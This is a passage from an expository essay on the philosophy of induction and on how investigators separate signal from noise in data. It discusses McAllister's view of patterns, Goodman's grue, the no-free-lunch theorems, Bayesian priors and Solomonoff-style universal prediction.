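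In 1997 McAllister also considered whether every pattern corresponds to a phenomenon, and rejected the idea because it would imply infinitely many phenomena. *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* (McAllister, 2009) accepts a very similar view, that every pattern in a data set is evidence of a structure in the world and that the world contains all possible structures. *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (McAllister, 2010) defends the same claims. McAllister's 2026 chapter *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* again gives every pattern an equal claim to reality, but leaves open how many distinct structures lie behind the patterns.

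In the 1997 paper, an investigator's choice determines which patterns are phenomena, but in the later work all the patterns are already real, and the choice determines only which ones the investigator studies. McAllister denies that this is relativism, because the world has all its structures no matter who is looking. But in both versions, what counts as signal and what counts as noise depends on the research project.

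The 2026 chapter illustrates this with the height of the sea. A global set of measurements contains several patterns on very different scales:

| Pattern | Example of its size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | About 20 km higher at the equator than at the poles | Earth's rotation |
| Large hills and valleys | About 150 m higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka | Uneven mass in the crust and mantle, which alters gravity |
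| Regional and local differences | About 0.2 m higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end | Tides, currents, wind, air pressure and water density |

For someone studying the effect of rotation, the ellipsoid is the signal and everything else is noise. That noise includes the hills and valleys, which are the signal for someone studying how mass is distributed inside Earth. Subtracting those too leaves a remainder that contains the difference at Panama, which is a hundred thousand times smaller than the first pattern and is the signal for someone studying ocean currents. None of them is mistaken, and each one's noise has known physical causes.

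Scientists have often found uses for what their colleagues treated as noise. Astronomers who studied starlight from the ground ignored the dark lines that atmospheric ozone adds to a star's spectrum. Elizabeth Griffin later reanalyzed the old spectra to learn how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were studying how satellites reflect radio waves when they detected microwave noise from the sky, which cosmologists now treat as evidence about the early universe.

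These cases show that a remainder may contain signal for somebody else. McAllister goes further and concludes that every remainder does, and that every pattern anyone could pick out has a cause, because the world causes the full value of each measurement and so some set of causes in the world must produce each component of that value. This doesn't follow, because an arbitrary way of splitting a reading into two numbers need not match any division among the causes of the whole reading. We can write the reading 327.4 as 1,327.4 minus 1,000, but no cause in the laboratory pushed the thermometer up to 1,327.4 degrees while another pulled it down by 1,000. McAllister replies to such doubts that the pattern is itself the evidence for its cause, but that assumes the point in dispute.

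### Prediction and economy

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross tried to separate real patterns from bogus ones by whether they predict new cases and shorten the description of the data. The 2026 chapter sets two conditions on any such criterion. It must not presuppose which structures the world contains, and must not depend on anybody's interests or conventions. A rule that only patterns with less than 10% noise are real, for example, would fail the second condition.

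Suppose we test the two patterns by prediction, and the next four readings of the lead are 327.6, 327.4, 327.7 and 327.3. The constant at 327.5 misses both the old and the new readings by 0.15 degrees on average. The alternating pattern misses the old readings by only 0.05 degrees but the new ones by 0.30. Most people would conclude that the alternation was an accident. McAllister argues that the new readings contain the alternating pattern too, only with more noise, so the investigator has learned only that the earlier estimate of its noise was too low. On this view, calling the pattern unreal because of the extra noise would make reality depend on an arbitrary threshold. McAllister also imagines a data set containing every observation ever made in science. It would contain every pattern at some noise level, and the order in which people had checked the patterns would be irrelevant.

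The 0.05-degree threshold in this argument is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the first four readings determined it. The argument also doesn't depend on the order of the readings, since an investigator could fit a pattern to any half of the complete data set and check it against the other half. But predictive success shows only that a pattern is good for predicting. The claim that the pattern corresponds to a structure in the world requires a further premise, which a learner doesn't need if its only goal is prediction.

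McAllister argues against economy with a thought experiment. A structure in the world causes pattern P, nothing causes pattern Q, and P gives the shortest description of the data. McAllister then keeps the structure but changes all the other causes at work in the experiment, choosing them so that Q gives the shortest description of the new data. P has the same cause as before, yet Q is now the more economical pattern. The example shows that a real cause can leave a pattern too faint to shorten a description, just as enough wrong dots would hide Dennett's black bars. It is less convincing as a case where the most economical pattern is bogus, because if someone has arranged the other causes until Q fits the data, Q now has a cause too.

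### What investigators already know

Woodward replied to McAllister that scientists bring prior assumptions to their data. If they have good reason to think that the melting point of an element depends only on which element it is, they will look for a constant and treat the alternation as noise, even when it fits better. McAllister answered that the evidence for this assumption can only be a pattern in some earlier data set, such as the measured melting points of other elements. Those data also contained infinitely many patterns, so the same question of which patterns count arises for them.

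Woodward's reply is effective against anyone who thinks that data alone can separate signal from noise, but it replaces the investigator's purpose with the investigator's prior assumptions. Unlike a wish to study one thing and not another, a belief about what melting points depend on can be false.

Causal knowledge can also come from interfering with the world. *What's the Signal?*, a conference paper on philosophers' use of the distinction, describes bursts called perytons in a radio telescope's data. They were stronger and more stable than fast radio bursts, which come from outside our galaxy, so the perytons would have fit Woodward's signs of a phenomenon better. Researchers then found that they could produce a peryton by opening the door of a running microwave oven in the break room. When they banned use of the oven during telescope hours, the perytons disappeared.

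Researchers identified the pattern's cause by opening the oven door, without having to stipulate a noise level. But the oven is as much a part of the world as a distant galaxy. Astronomers treat perytons as artifacts, whereas an engineer looking for sources of radio interference would have been glad to find such a clear signal. Causal knowledge can therefore show that some explanations of a pattern are better than others, but which causes are of interest still depends on the investigator's purpose.

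Woodward also suggested a test that doesn't mention purposes. If a pattern corresponds to a phenomenon, what remains after subtracting it should look random. McAllister objects that cosmologists don't follow this rule. They take fluctuations of about 0.00007 degrees in the microwave radiation from the sky as evidence that the universe is geometrically flat. Subtracting only these fluctuations leaves a remainder that is far from random, because it includes a pattern about fifty times larger that comes from Earth's motion. Woodward's test works better if we apply it to all the known patterns together. If the remainder still has structure after cosmologists subtract them all, they have missed something. This version doesn't depend on a purpose, but it also doesn't single out one of the known patterns as the signal.

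### Compression without a chosen noise level

In another paper, *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), McAllister claimed that raw data sets are incompressible, because each measurement depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005, and Wheeler recounts the exchange in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (2019). One of McAllister's examples was Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The formula matched the measurements available to Balmer to within one part in 40,000, but not exactly, so McAllister denied that it compressed them.

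Twardy and colleagues pointed to minimum message length, a close relative of minimum description length. The message has two parts, a curve that serves as the model and a remainder that gives each measurement's distance from the curve. A formula as accurate as Balmer's fixes roughly the first four digits of each wavelength, so the message has to list only the remaining digits. They said that dozens or even hundreds of papers had compressed real data this way, in fields from psychiatry to wildfire prediction.

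McAllister answered Twardy and colleagues in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005). According to Wheeler, McAllister's main objection was that the message still contains one entry for every measurement, so an infinite data set would need an infinite message. Wheeler replies that nobody has shown that the universe contains infinite data. Twardy and colleagues are right about any data set that a scientist could collect.

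In the 1997 argument, someone had to stipulate an acceptable noise level. Minimum message length makes this unnecessary, because the best noise level is whichever makes the total message shortest. Across all eight readings of the lead, the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings both average 327.5, so describing an alternating pattern would add a number to the message without shortening the rest of it.

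Someone must still choose the code, as with two-part descriptions in general. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians* (Dowe, Gardner and Oppy) presents minimum message length as a Bayesian method, and in a Bayesian method a code amounts to a set of prior probabilities. The investigator's purpose also matters after the shortest message is found. The shortest message about the height of the sea would probably include the ellipsoid, the hills and valleys, and many of the local differences, because each of them saves bits. Someone studying the Earth's rotation would still have to decide to ignore everything but the ellipsoid.

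Wheeler brings purpose in openly by distinguishing lossless compression, which preserves the data exactly, from lossy compression, which discards some of the data to save more space. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(l/g), where l is the length and g the strength of gravity, is lossy because it ignores friction, air resistance and the width of the swing. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the use. Someone checking a medical diagnosis may need every detail of an image that others would happily view in lossy form.

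### When the noise is the evidence

Bogen (2010), in *Noise in the World*, disagrees with both Woodward and McAllister. Bogen's example is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity as a fluctuating voltage. Researchers studying the response to a sound often play it many times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the sound cancels out. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki instead drew conclusions about how the brain works by analyzing the noise in EEG data.

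This seems to support McAllister, since one laboratory's noise has become another's signal. But it also exposes a limit in the equation F = A + R, which treats every pattern as something we can subtract from the data. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the strength of the fluctuations depends on their frequency. The answer describes the recording as a whole, so subtracting it from the voltage at each moment would make no sense. Bogen's case therefore counts against McAllister's definition of a pattern more than against the idea that the investigator's purpose separates signal from noise, because the researcher who studies the fluctuations and the one who averages them away still differ in what they want to know.

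### Structure relative to a target

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek gave the role of purpose a mathematical form in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999). Their method requires the investigator to name a target variable Y, which is whatever the data X are supposed to be informative about. It measures information by

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. This quantity, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. It is zero if the two are independent. The learner then looks for a summary T, computed from X alone, that minimizes

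I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that the summary keeps about the data, and the second gives credit for the bits that are informative about the target, Y. The number β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. The name refers to squeezing the data through a narrow neck that lets through only what is relevant to Y.

A speech recording shows what difference the target makes. Imagine a very simple system in which each recording contains six bits. One bit says which of two words someone spoke, two bits say which of four people spoke it, and three bits describe the room and the microphone. All the combinations are equally likely. For any β greater than 1, the best summaries are these:

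| Target | Bits kept | Bits discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 | 5 |
| Speaker | 2 | 4 |
| Word and speaker | 3 | 3 |
| The recording itself | 6 | 0 |

A transcription program should treat the speaker's identity as noise, while a program that identifies speakers should treat the word as noise. If word and speaker affected separate parts of the recording, the summaries for the two tasks would have nothing in common. The method gives no answer without a target. In real speech, the same features can matter to both tasks. Pitch helps to identify the speaker and in English seldom changes which word it is, but an accent changes the vowels, so a transcription program may do better if it takes some account of who is speaking.

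The investigator also has to choose β, which plays the same role as McAllister's stipulated noise level. Suppose the target is whether someone said "yes" or "no", and four kinds of recording are equally common. In a clear "yes" the word is certain, in a muffled "yes" it is 75% likely to be "yes", and the two kinds of "no" mirror these. A summary that keeps all four kinds apart uses 2 bits and provides 0.594 bits of information about the word. Merging each muffled kind with its clear counterpart reduces the summary to 1 bit, which provides 0.456 bits of information about the word. An empty summary is the best of the three when β is below about 2.2, the one-bit summary is best from there to about 7.3, and the two-bit summary is best above that. The difference between clear and muffled speech is therefore signal for some values of β and noise for others.

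Once the investigator has chosen Y and β, however, the rest is a matter of fact. Whether a recording contains information about the speaker depends on the probabilities that connect voices with people, not on what the investigator wants. The target also doesn't have to be anyone's special interest. If Y is the next second of the recording, the best summary keeps whatever helps to predict it, which is close to the criterion that Dennett and Ladyman favored. Prediction is then one purpose among others, though a great many learners share it.

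The formula requires the probabilities connecting X and Y, but in practice the learner has to estimate them from examples. Suppose that in every training recording a man with a deep voice says "yes" and a woman with a high voice says "no". A program trained to identify the word can get them all right using only pitch, but it will then fail when the woman says "yes". Its designers stated their purpose correctly, but identifying the word by pitch fits the recordings as well as identifying it by its speech sounds.

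## The view that prior assumptions draw the line

A rule based on pitch fits the training recordings as well as one based on speech sounds, so the speech program will ignore pitch only if its designers build in that preference. On the view that prior assumptions draw the line, every learner must already favor some rules over others, because for any prediction it makes, some other rule fits its data equally well and contradicts that prediction. Woodward appealed to such an assumption when he replied to McAllister that scientists expect an element's melting point to be constant.

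### Hume's problem and Goodman's

In 1739, David Hume asked what reasoning leads us from the fact that bread has nourished us so far to the expectation that the next loaf will too. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't prove this principle, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience can't support it either, because we would have to assume the principle to argue that it will keep holding because it has held so far. Hume concluded that habit, not reason, makes us expect bread to nourish us.

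In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the principle wouldn't help much even if we could prove it. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Nothing has to change color to be grue. If all emeralds are grue, then the ones people examine before t are green and all the others are blue.

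Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t is still in the future, also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and neither hypothesis leaves any noise. Yet they make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after t. The future would resemble the past under either hypothesis, since emeralds would stay green under the first and grue under the second. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that we have to choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past before we can use induction, and that we can't use induction to justify that choice.

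Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to things examined before t if they are green and to all other things if they are round. Every emerald examined so far is grund, so the same evidence could support the prediction that the remaining emeralds are round. According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we could confirm almost anything by choosing strange words carefully, and grue is one more case of underdetermination.

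Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", and would think that our word was the artificial one. Goodman's solution was to favor words that people have often used in earlier predictions, which supports "green" because it has a long record of such use and "grue" has none.

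### Counting the rules that fit

Goodman compared two hypotheses, but the no-free-lunch theorems cover all possible hypotheses. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the theorems as a formal version of Hume's worry. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a no-free-lunch theorem that takes only a few lines to prove.

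Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and an unknown function f assigns one output to each input. The learner sees the correct outputs for m of the inputs. A function that agrees with these observations can take any of the k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Now choose any input x′ that the learner hasn't seen and any output y′. Requiring that f(x′) = y′ fixes one more value, which leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions. The share of the fitting functions that give y′ at x′ is therefore

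kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ / kⁿ⁻ᵐ = 1/k

and it is the same for every y′. However the learner uses the data, its prediction is right for exactly one in k of the functions that could have produced them.

In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The question is what f(0) is. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the observations, or about 288 quintillion, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess 0, using the rule

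f₁(x) = x

But another rule fits just as well:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic is modulo 19, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 more than −361, a multiple of 19, so f₂(0) = 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is a multiple of 19 only at 4, 8 and 11, so the two rules disagree at all 16 inputs the learner hasn't seen.

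f₂ belongs to both large and small classes of functions. A statistician might object that it comes from the polynomials of degree three or less, a class large enough to overfit three points. There are 130,321 of these in this arithmetic, and only 361 straight lines. But f₂ is also one of the 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This class looks contrived, because Ebtekar and colleagues took its first two terms from f₂. Still, if f₂ is the true function, a learner will do well with this class and badly with straight lines. A small class protects against overfitting, but a learner that picks the wrong one will underfit. Preferring polynomials of low degree is not a general solution either. The function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very poorly.

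### Why experience with other problems meets the same theorem

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the count also applies if someone defends f₁ by saying that simple rules have worked well in the past. Suppose, generously, that a learner facing a series of N problems finds out the whole correct function after each one. There are kⁿ possible functions, so we can number them. The series is then a function from a problem's position to the number of its correct function. After m problems the theorem applies again, with N in place of n and kⁿ in place of k. Even if the first thousand problems all had straight-line solutions, there are still as many ways to continue the series with f₂ as with f₁.

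The theorem also applies to evolution. In a hypothetical infinite population, each creature is born with one function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings a new input, and a creature survives only if its function gives the correct output. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has those three values right. But if the original population contained all the functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will live through the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Natural selection here does what Bayes' rule does to a uniform prior. It removes the functions that don't fit and leaves the others equally common.

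Wolpert draws the same conclusion about two professors, Smith and Jones, who design algorithms. Smith's algorithms have usually done better so far, but the possible universes that fit this record include as many in which Jones's do better from now on as in which Smith's do. The argument also undermines Goodman's solution, which relied on the record of the word "green". Like Hume's argument about experience, it shows that a method's past success supports its future success only if we assume that the past is a guide to the future.

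### What the theorems do and don't show

The count gives every function equal weight, and critics have asked why anyone should. Wolpert replies that the theorems don't claim that the world is like that. How well an algorithm can expect to do is a sum over all functions,

Σ P(f) × (performance of the algorithm on f)

where P(f) is the probability that f is the function the world presents. If P is uniform, every algorithm gets the same total, so any advantage must come from a match between the algorithm and P. Pointing out that the real P isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm it favors. If we average over all possible choices of P, the algorithms come out equal again.

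Wolpert compares cross-validation, in which a scientist tries several algorithms on data held back from training and chooses the one that does best, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all functions, the two do equally well on new inputs. Wolpert says it is hard to imagine a scientist using anti-cross-validation, but our confidence in cross-validation amounts to an assumption about P that nobody has managed to write down.

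Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, think that this takes the uniform average too seriously. They imagine someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is right all three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three and never in one, so if the histories are equally probable, every method averages 50%. But making them equally probable means treating each morning as a fair coin toss, whatever happened before. That assumption makes learning impossible, so it is unsurprising that no method beats another. Averaging over choices of P raises the same question about how to weight those choices. In their view, Wolpert needs to justify the uniform weighting and has not done so.

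They do accept the weaker statement that, for any method that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. This statement doesn't depend on an average. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) collects results of this kind for methods that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. Every such method has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite prediction. If success on a sequence means always being right from some point on, the two never succeed on the same sequence.

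Every method can also be improved. We can build a sequence s by always choosing the bit that the method does not predict, so that it gets every bit wrong. A second method can predict s until the data differ from it, then copy the original method. It succeeds wherever the original does, and also on s. So methods are not all equivalent, but none is best. Successes are also rare. Once a method stops making mistakes, its predictions fix the rest of the sequence, so it can succeed on at most one sequence for each finite opening. We could number all the finite openings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number.

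For Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the way out is to notice that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model class. The obvious method of choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is an example, because it does nothing until someone supplies a class F of rules to choose from. If F is finite and the n training examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule is higher than that of the best rule in F by at most

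√(ln|F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of rules. With 361 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the source is. Choosing the rule with the most training errors has the opposite guarantee, that its error rate will be close to the worst in F. They call it an aberration to say that the two methods are equally justified.

Wolpert objects that such guarantees cover all inputs, including those in the training data, and that nobody can turn them into claims about unseen inputs without assuming something about P. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the error on all inputs and the error on unseen inputs are usually almost the same in practice. The guarantee and the theorem are compatible. If the labels of a huge set of inputs were random, every rule in a small class would be wrong about half the time. The chosen rule would be nearly as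 good as the best one in the class, as guaranteed, but even the best one would be useless. The guarantee is useful only if F contains a good rule, and the user has to choose such a class.

This answers the charge that all methods are equally arbitrary, but the choice of class still has to be justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald borrow an idea from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims. Every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The student with the spring has to assume only that stretch increases in proportion to weight, and can defend that by citing experiments on other springs. But those experiments relied on their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the chain of justification leads back to Hume's problem.

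### Priors as personal beliefs

Subjective Bayesians treat every probability, including a prior, as a degree of belief, so they don't regard the need for a prior as a defect. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* explains that Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the approach, took this to imply that someone who holds a prior is willing to bet small sums at the odds it gives.

The main restriction is that a person's beliefs must be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.6. This person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails. The two tickets cost $1.20 and return $1 however the coin lands, so the buyer is sure to lose 20 cents. Coherent beliefs never commit anyone to a sure loss.

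Subjectivists hold that any coherent prior is rational if its owner updates it by Bayes' rule. Objectivists hold instead that people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, as *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* explains. For a subjectivist, someone who gives "all emeralds are green" a prior of 0.99 doesn't have to defend it, and someone who prefers "all emeralds are grue" is eccentric but not irrational. People who believe their own priors must also believe that following Bayes' rule gives them the lowest expected error. The no-free-lunch theorem won't worry them, because they don't believe that all functions are equally probable.

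Objectivists need a prior that expresses ignorance, and they have struggled to agree on one. Let p be a coin's chance of landing heads. Thomas Bayes suggested treating all values of p as equally probable, and Laplace later did the same. But then the values of p² aren't equally probable. The chance that p² is below 1/4 is one half, when it would be one quarter if they were. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes how the wish to avoid this dependence on scale led to Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1.

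*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* uses a bet to test whether people believe Jeffreys' prior for p, a coin's probability of heads. You win 11 cents if p is within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, and you pay 100 cents if it is within 0.01 of one half. The prior gives the winning range a probability of about 12.7% and the losing range about 1.3%, so the bet has an expected profit of roughly a tenth of a cent. Hardly anyone would take it on an ordinary coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that most practitioners choose their priors partly for convenience or for protection against the worst case. The claim that Bayesian methods are optimal given one's own beliefs doesn't apply to a prior that nobody believes.

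### When priors wash out

The standard defense of subjective priors is that they wash out, meaning that people who start with different priors come to agree as the data accumulate. A coin shows how this works. The Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and its mean is a/(a + b). If the coin then lands heads h times and tails t times, the probability of that sequence is pʰ(1 − p)ᵗ. Multiplying the two gives a Beta(a + h, b + t) posterior, so updating amounts to adding the counts.

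One person might start with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), on a coin landing heads, and another with a Beta(20, 2) prior, which strongly favors heads. The first person would reach the second person's prior after seeing 19 heads and one tail.

| Data | Mean from Beta(1, 1) | Mean from Beta(20, 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 20/22 = 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | 6/12 = 0.500 | 25/32 = 0.781 | 0.281 |
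| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 501/1,002 = 0.500 | 520/1,022 = 0.509 | 0.009 |

After ten tosses, the person who expected heads still puts the chance of heads at 78% and treats the shortage of heads as mostly bad luck. After 1,000 tosses, the two people's estimates differ by less than one percentage point. Each posterior then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the disagreement is smaller than either person's uncertainty.

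*Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* notes that such agreement is certain only under strong conditions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave the best-known one in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that could happen in an endless series of observations. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. In other words, Q hasn't ruled out anything that P allows. Blackwell and Dubins proved that in this case

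sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n grows

with probability one according to P. Here x₁, …, xₙ are the first n observations, and "sup" stands for the largest difference over all events A, including events in the distant future.

The two coin priors meet the condition in both directions. Someone certain that the coin is exactly fair does not meet it, because they give probability zero to a long-run frequency of heads between 0.6 and 0.8, to which the uniform prior gives probability 0.2. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, this person will go on predicting 50% forever and treat the extra heads as noise. The theorem also gives no speed of convergence, and it guarantees convergence only with probability one according to P. No forecasting method can learn every possible source of data in this way. Belot shows that the sources any given method can learn form a meagre set, which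 mathematicians regard as negligibly small.

Accumulating data do nothing to separate hypotheses that agree about those data. Bayes' rule gives

p(green | d) / p(grue | d) = [p(d | green) / p(d | grue)] × [p(green) / p(grue)]

If d is a million green emeralds examined before t, both hypotheses imply that each one would be green. The ratio in the first brackets is therefore 1, and odds that began at 99 to 1 in favor of "green" stay at 99 to 1. The first emerald examined after t would rule out one of these two hypotheses, but other versions of "grue" have later values of t.

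A learner whose prior covers all the versions can still learn. Suppose it gives "green" a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half among hypotheses on which the first blue emerald is the first one examined, the second, the third and so on, with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. After n green emeralds, the surviving blue hypotheses have a combined prior of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the odds on "green" are 2ⁿ to 1, or 1,024 to 1 after ten emeralds. If the learner instead spreads the second half evenly over the first million emeralds, ten green ones leave the odds barely above even. The emeralds are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior over when the switch happens.

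Some rival hypotheses make the same predictions about all possible data. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created fossils already in the rocks. If a version of this idea matches every prediction of geology, no data can change the prior odds between the two. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* uses the idea to show why theorems about the convergence of opinion can fail, and adds that most people find it implausible but have trouble giving a philosophical argument against it.

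*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* lists the usual replies to the charge that priors are subjective: some subjectivity is unavoidable in any serious analysis, many sensible priors lead to similar results, and writing a prior down lets others see what the analyst assumed. These are good reasons for a demographer to use Bayesian methods. But the second reply applies only to "sensible" priors, so it excludes anyone who prefers "grue" before any data arrive.

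### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses a prior that includes every computable hypothesis. Suppose a universal computer U runs a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin tosses. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so short programs contribute most. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is a one is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a one.

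Its main guarantee follows from this definition. Measure a predictor's loss on x by adding up log₂(1/probability) for each bit, using the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. The total is log₂(1/ν(x)) for a predictor that gives the whole string probability ν(x). If ℓ bits are enough to specify that predictor to U, then it contributes at least 2⁻ˡν(x) to M(x). Taking logarithms gives

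loss of M ≤ loss of ν + ℓ

for every string x, however long. Against a rival with a 100-bit program, Solomonoff's method loses at most 100 extra bits in total. Over a million observations that is 0.0001 bits each. If the data have no pattern that a program can exploit, M will predict badly, but so will its computable rivals. No computer can calculate M exactly, however, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce more output.

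The guarantee depends on the choice of U, and the constant in the invariance theorem can determine the result when data are scarce. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result of Jan Leike and Hutter that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over strings of a fixed length. They also point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, since we can always invent a code that gives short names to whatever the prior favors.

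A writer on an internet forum argued that when data is sparse, the choice of programming language matters more than the data. The numbers 1, 2, 3 could continue with 4, or with 5 as in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. If the language has a library function for the Fibonacci sequence but none for counting, the shorter program may predict 5. The same could happen if the function were in any other code already on the computer.

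The same writer argued that a learner can't make up for weak priors just by minimizing its error on past data. The example was a sequence with a one for every whole number whose first digit is odd and a zero for every other number. About 78% of the numbers up to 1,999 begin with an odd digit, but only 51% of the numbers up to 8,999 do. By 19,999 the figure is back to 78%, and it keeps swinging like this forever. A learner that estimates the long-run frequency of ones will never settle on a value, because that frequency doesn't exist. However, this failure comes from the learner's model class, not from learning from data in general. A short program can compute the whole sequence, so Solomonoff's method would soon predict it almost perfectly.

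A commenter objected that changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant, whereas the data can have an arbitrarily large effect. That is true, but it doesn't refute a claim about sparse data. If a new language shortens one hypothesis by 50 bits relative to another, its prior odds rise by a factor of 2⁵⁰. If each observation then halves those odds, it takes 50 observations to cancel the advantage, so three numbers are far too few. And if the two hypotheses agree about the data so far, as "green" and "grue" do, the advantage remains however many observations there are.

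### Favoring what the learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no programming language is the right one in an absolute sense. They propose favoring predictors that are accessible to the learner, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. How accessible something is depends on everything the learner already has at its disposal, which they call its information vantage point. For example, someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to reproduce the play, while others need the full text or a shorter, compressed file.

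To make this exact, they give the universal computer U a second input q, which holds all existing information, such as copies of the learner's files and the World Wide Web. M_q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces an output beginning with x. If q contains a programming language, a short program can fetch and use it, so the choice of U matters much less.

Their theorem compares M_q with any rival predictor that runs on code p:

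loss of M_q − loss of rival ≤ log₂ [ M_pq(x) / M_q(x) ] + c

M_pq is the same method with access to both p and q, so the logarithm is the number of bits that p would save in predicting x for a learner that already has q. The constant c depends only on U. The proof takes two steps. The rival can't do much better than Solomonoff's method with access to p, because that method includes the rival among its programs. That method can't do much better than M_pq, because programs with access to q don't have to use it.

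Suppose x is 1,000 coin tosses and the rival's code contains a copy of them. The rival has no loss, while M_q loses about 1,000 bits. The bound allows this because p contains 1,000 bits of information about x. But nobody could have written that code without knowing how the coins would land. It has also been proved that no short program can create such information, even by using random numbers. A rival can therefore beat M_q by a wide margin only if its code already contains information missing from q about the data.

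This breaks the symmetry between the two rules on 19 points. Ebtekar and colleagues say they could easily write a program that settles on f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4. To settle on f₂ before seeing all three values, a program would need equivalent information built in.

Critics named in the paper, including Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg, have disputed the claim that Solomonoff's method is the gold standard for induction. Wolpert objected to an earlier attempt by Tor Lattimore and Hutter to answer the no-free-lunch theorems in this way, arguing that a preference for short programs is just one more assumed prior. The new theorem partly avoids this objection because it compares M_q with its rivals on any data, without assuming that the world favors short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that they can't be sure M_q will predict accurately. They also reject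 the argument that short programs are a good bet because real data have proved simple, since that argument again relies on learning from past problems.

The theorem therefore gives a learner a reason to use M_q without showing that its predictions will come true. It also doesn't make the line between signal and noise the same for everyone. People whose books and software all used "grue" and "bleen" would find "all emeralds are grue" the more accessible hypothesis, and the bound would hold for them too. And no computer can calculate M_q, even though the argument favors predictors that we could use.

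## The view that tests against chance and new data draw the line

Working statisticians usually ask how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one they found, and whether the pattern predicts data they didn't use to find it. They seldom write down a prior over all programs. On the view that these two tests draw the line, a pattern that passes both is signal, and the rest of the data counts as noise until someone finds another pattern that passes.

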